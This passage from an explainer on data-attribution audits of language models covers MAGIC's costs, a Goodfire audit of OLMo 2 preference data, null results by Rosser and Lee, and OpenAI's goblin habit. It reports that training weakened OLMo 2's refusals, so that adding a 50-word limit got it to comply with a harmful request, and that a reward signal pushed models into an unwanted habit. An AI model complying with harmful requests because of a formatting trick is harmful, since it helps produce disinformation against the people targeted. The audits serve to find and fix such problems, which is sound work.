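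The bad-advice fine-tune by Paulo and colleagues would take about 370 steps, a borderline length. In one *MathaMAGICal* test with a stretch of 400 steps, the correlation was already about zero, although that test also used fewer examples per step. An auditor should therefore check MAGIC's scores by retraining rather than rely on its near-perfect results in earlier tests.

*MathaMAGICal* also gives a reason to investigate groups of data before individual examples. When the researchers changed the seed, the ranking of individual blocks of text changed almost completely, with correlations of at most 0.09. But the same two kinds of data, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts, kept appearing among the most influential blocks. The model solved none of 200 test problems after all the worked examples were removed, compared with 148 after data was removed at random. Part of this effect probably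 came from the worked examples having the same format as the test.

### One question or a million

If a fine-tuning run costs $1,000, answering one question with MAGIC costs three to five times that, or $3,000 to $5,000. Checking the answer with ten retrainings costs another $10,000. A developer could easily justify spending $15,000 to find out why a popular chatbot gives dangerous advice. A music platform that wanted a separate answer for each of a million songs would need at least $3 billion, even without the checks.

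Ilyas and Engstrom report that for a single output of a small image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one graphics chip, while TRAK and EKFAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But the running time of TRAK and EKFAC hardly rises with more outputs, so MAGIC loses its speed advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 outputs.

An auditor can also analyse many outputs at once, because a single backward pass can handle any weighted sum of them, as Chen and colleagues note. The auditor could give harmful answers a positive weight and harmless ones a negative weight, so that features they share, such as giving advice at all, would largely cancel out. Paulo and colleagues weighted answers this way using methods that need less compute.

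### An audit of a developer's own data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, applied the audit loop to the data that the Allen Institute for AI used to train OLMo 2 7B. One training stage used 378,000 pairs of answers, each pair with one accepted and one rejected answer to the same prompt, to make the model prefer the accepted kind.

This stage unintentionally weakened the model's refusals. Before it, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but complied 95% of the time if the user added a 50-word limit. The researchers found the same pattern across 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions from a collection of real conversations.

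To find the cause, they collected 150 prompts on which training had changed a refusal into compliance, and averaged the differences in activations between the new answers and the old ones. They then calculated the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected answers in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of this difference matched that of the average. In the top pairs, the accepted answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had chosen the accepted answers by grading several candidates against a rubric, so the grading had rewarded compliance with these requests.

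Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an AI judge. The two more expensive methods did better when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs, but the cheap ranking did best with 30,000.

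The researchers also traced the behaviour to particular models among the 20 that had written the answers. Dropping every pair that included an answer from the four most suspect models reduced harmful answers by 84%. But if all 20 models wrote equally many answers, this would remove about 37% of the pairs, so the result isn't fairly comparable with removing 8%. Each ranking method also identified a different set of four models, so the evidence against some of them is weak.

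The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its training data and intermediate models, so outsiders could run this audit. Only the developer could do the same for a closed model.

### When the cause is somewhere else

The audit loop can also show that the suspected examples are not responsible for a behaviour. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its own fine-tuning data, and tried to remove seven behaviours. For all of them except refusing harmful requests, removing the top-ranked 10% of examples worked no better than removing a random 10%, whichever method they used.

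About 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% of examples ranked highest for that habit didn't make the model write such phrases less often. Removing every bold marker from the training data didn't make the model use bold text less. Most of the habits also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model only on coding problems. They suspect that the model had learned a general assistant character at an earlier stage, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings it out. If so, an auditor who searched only the fine-tuning data would not find the cause.

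The cause of a behaviour may be a reward signal, a score that training uses to reinforce good answers, rather than a training example. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes how OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. A "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal that had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. The habit then spread to other personalities through a feedback loop in training.

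According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the reward signal and filtered training data containing creature words. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees who tested it noticed the goblins immediately.
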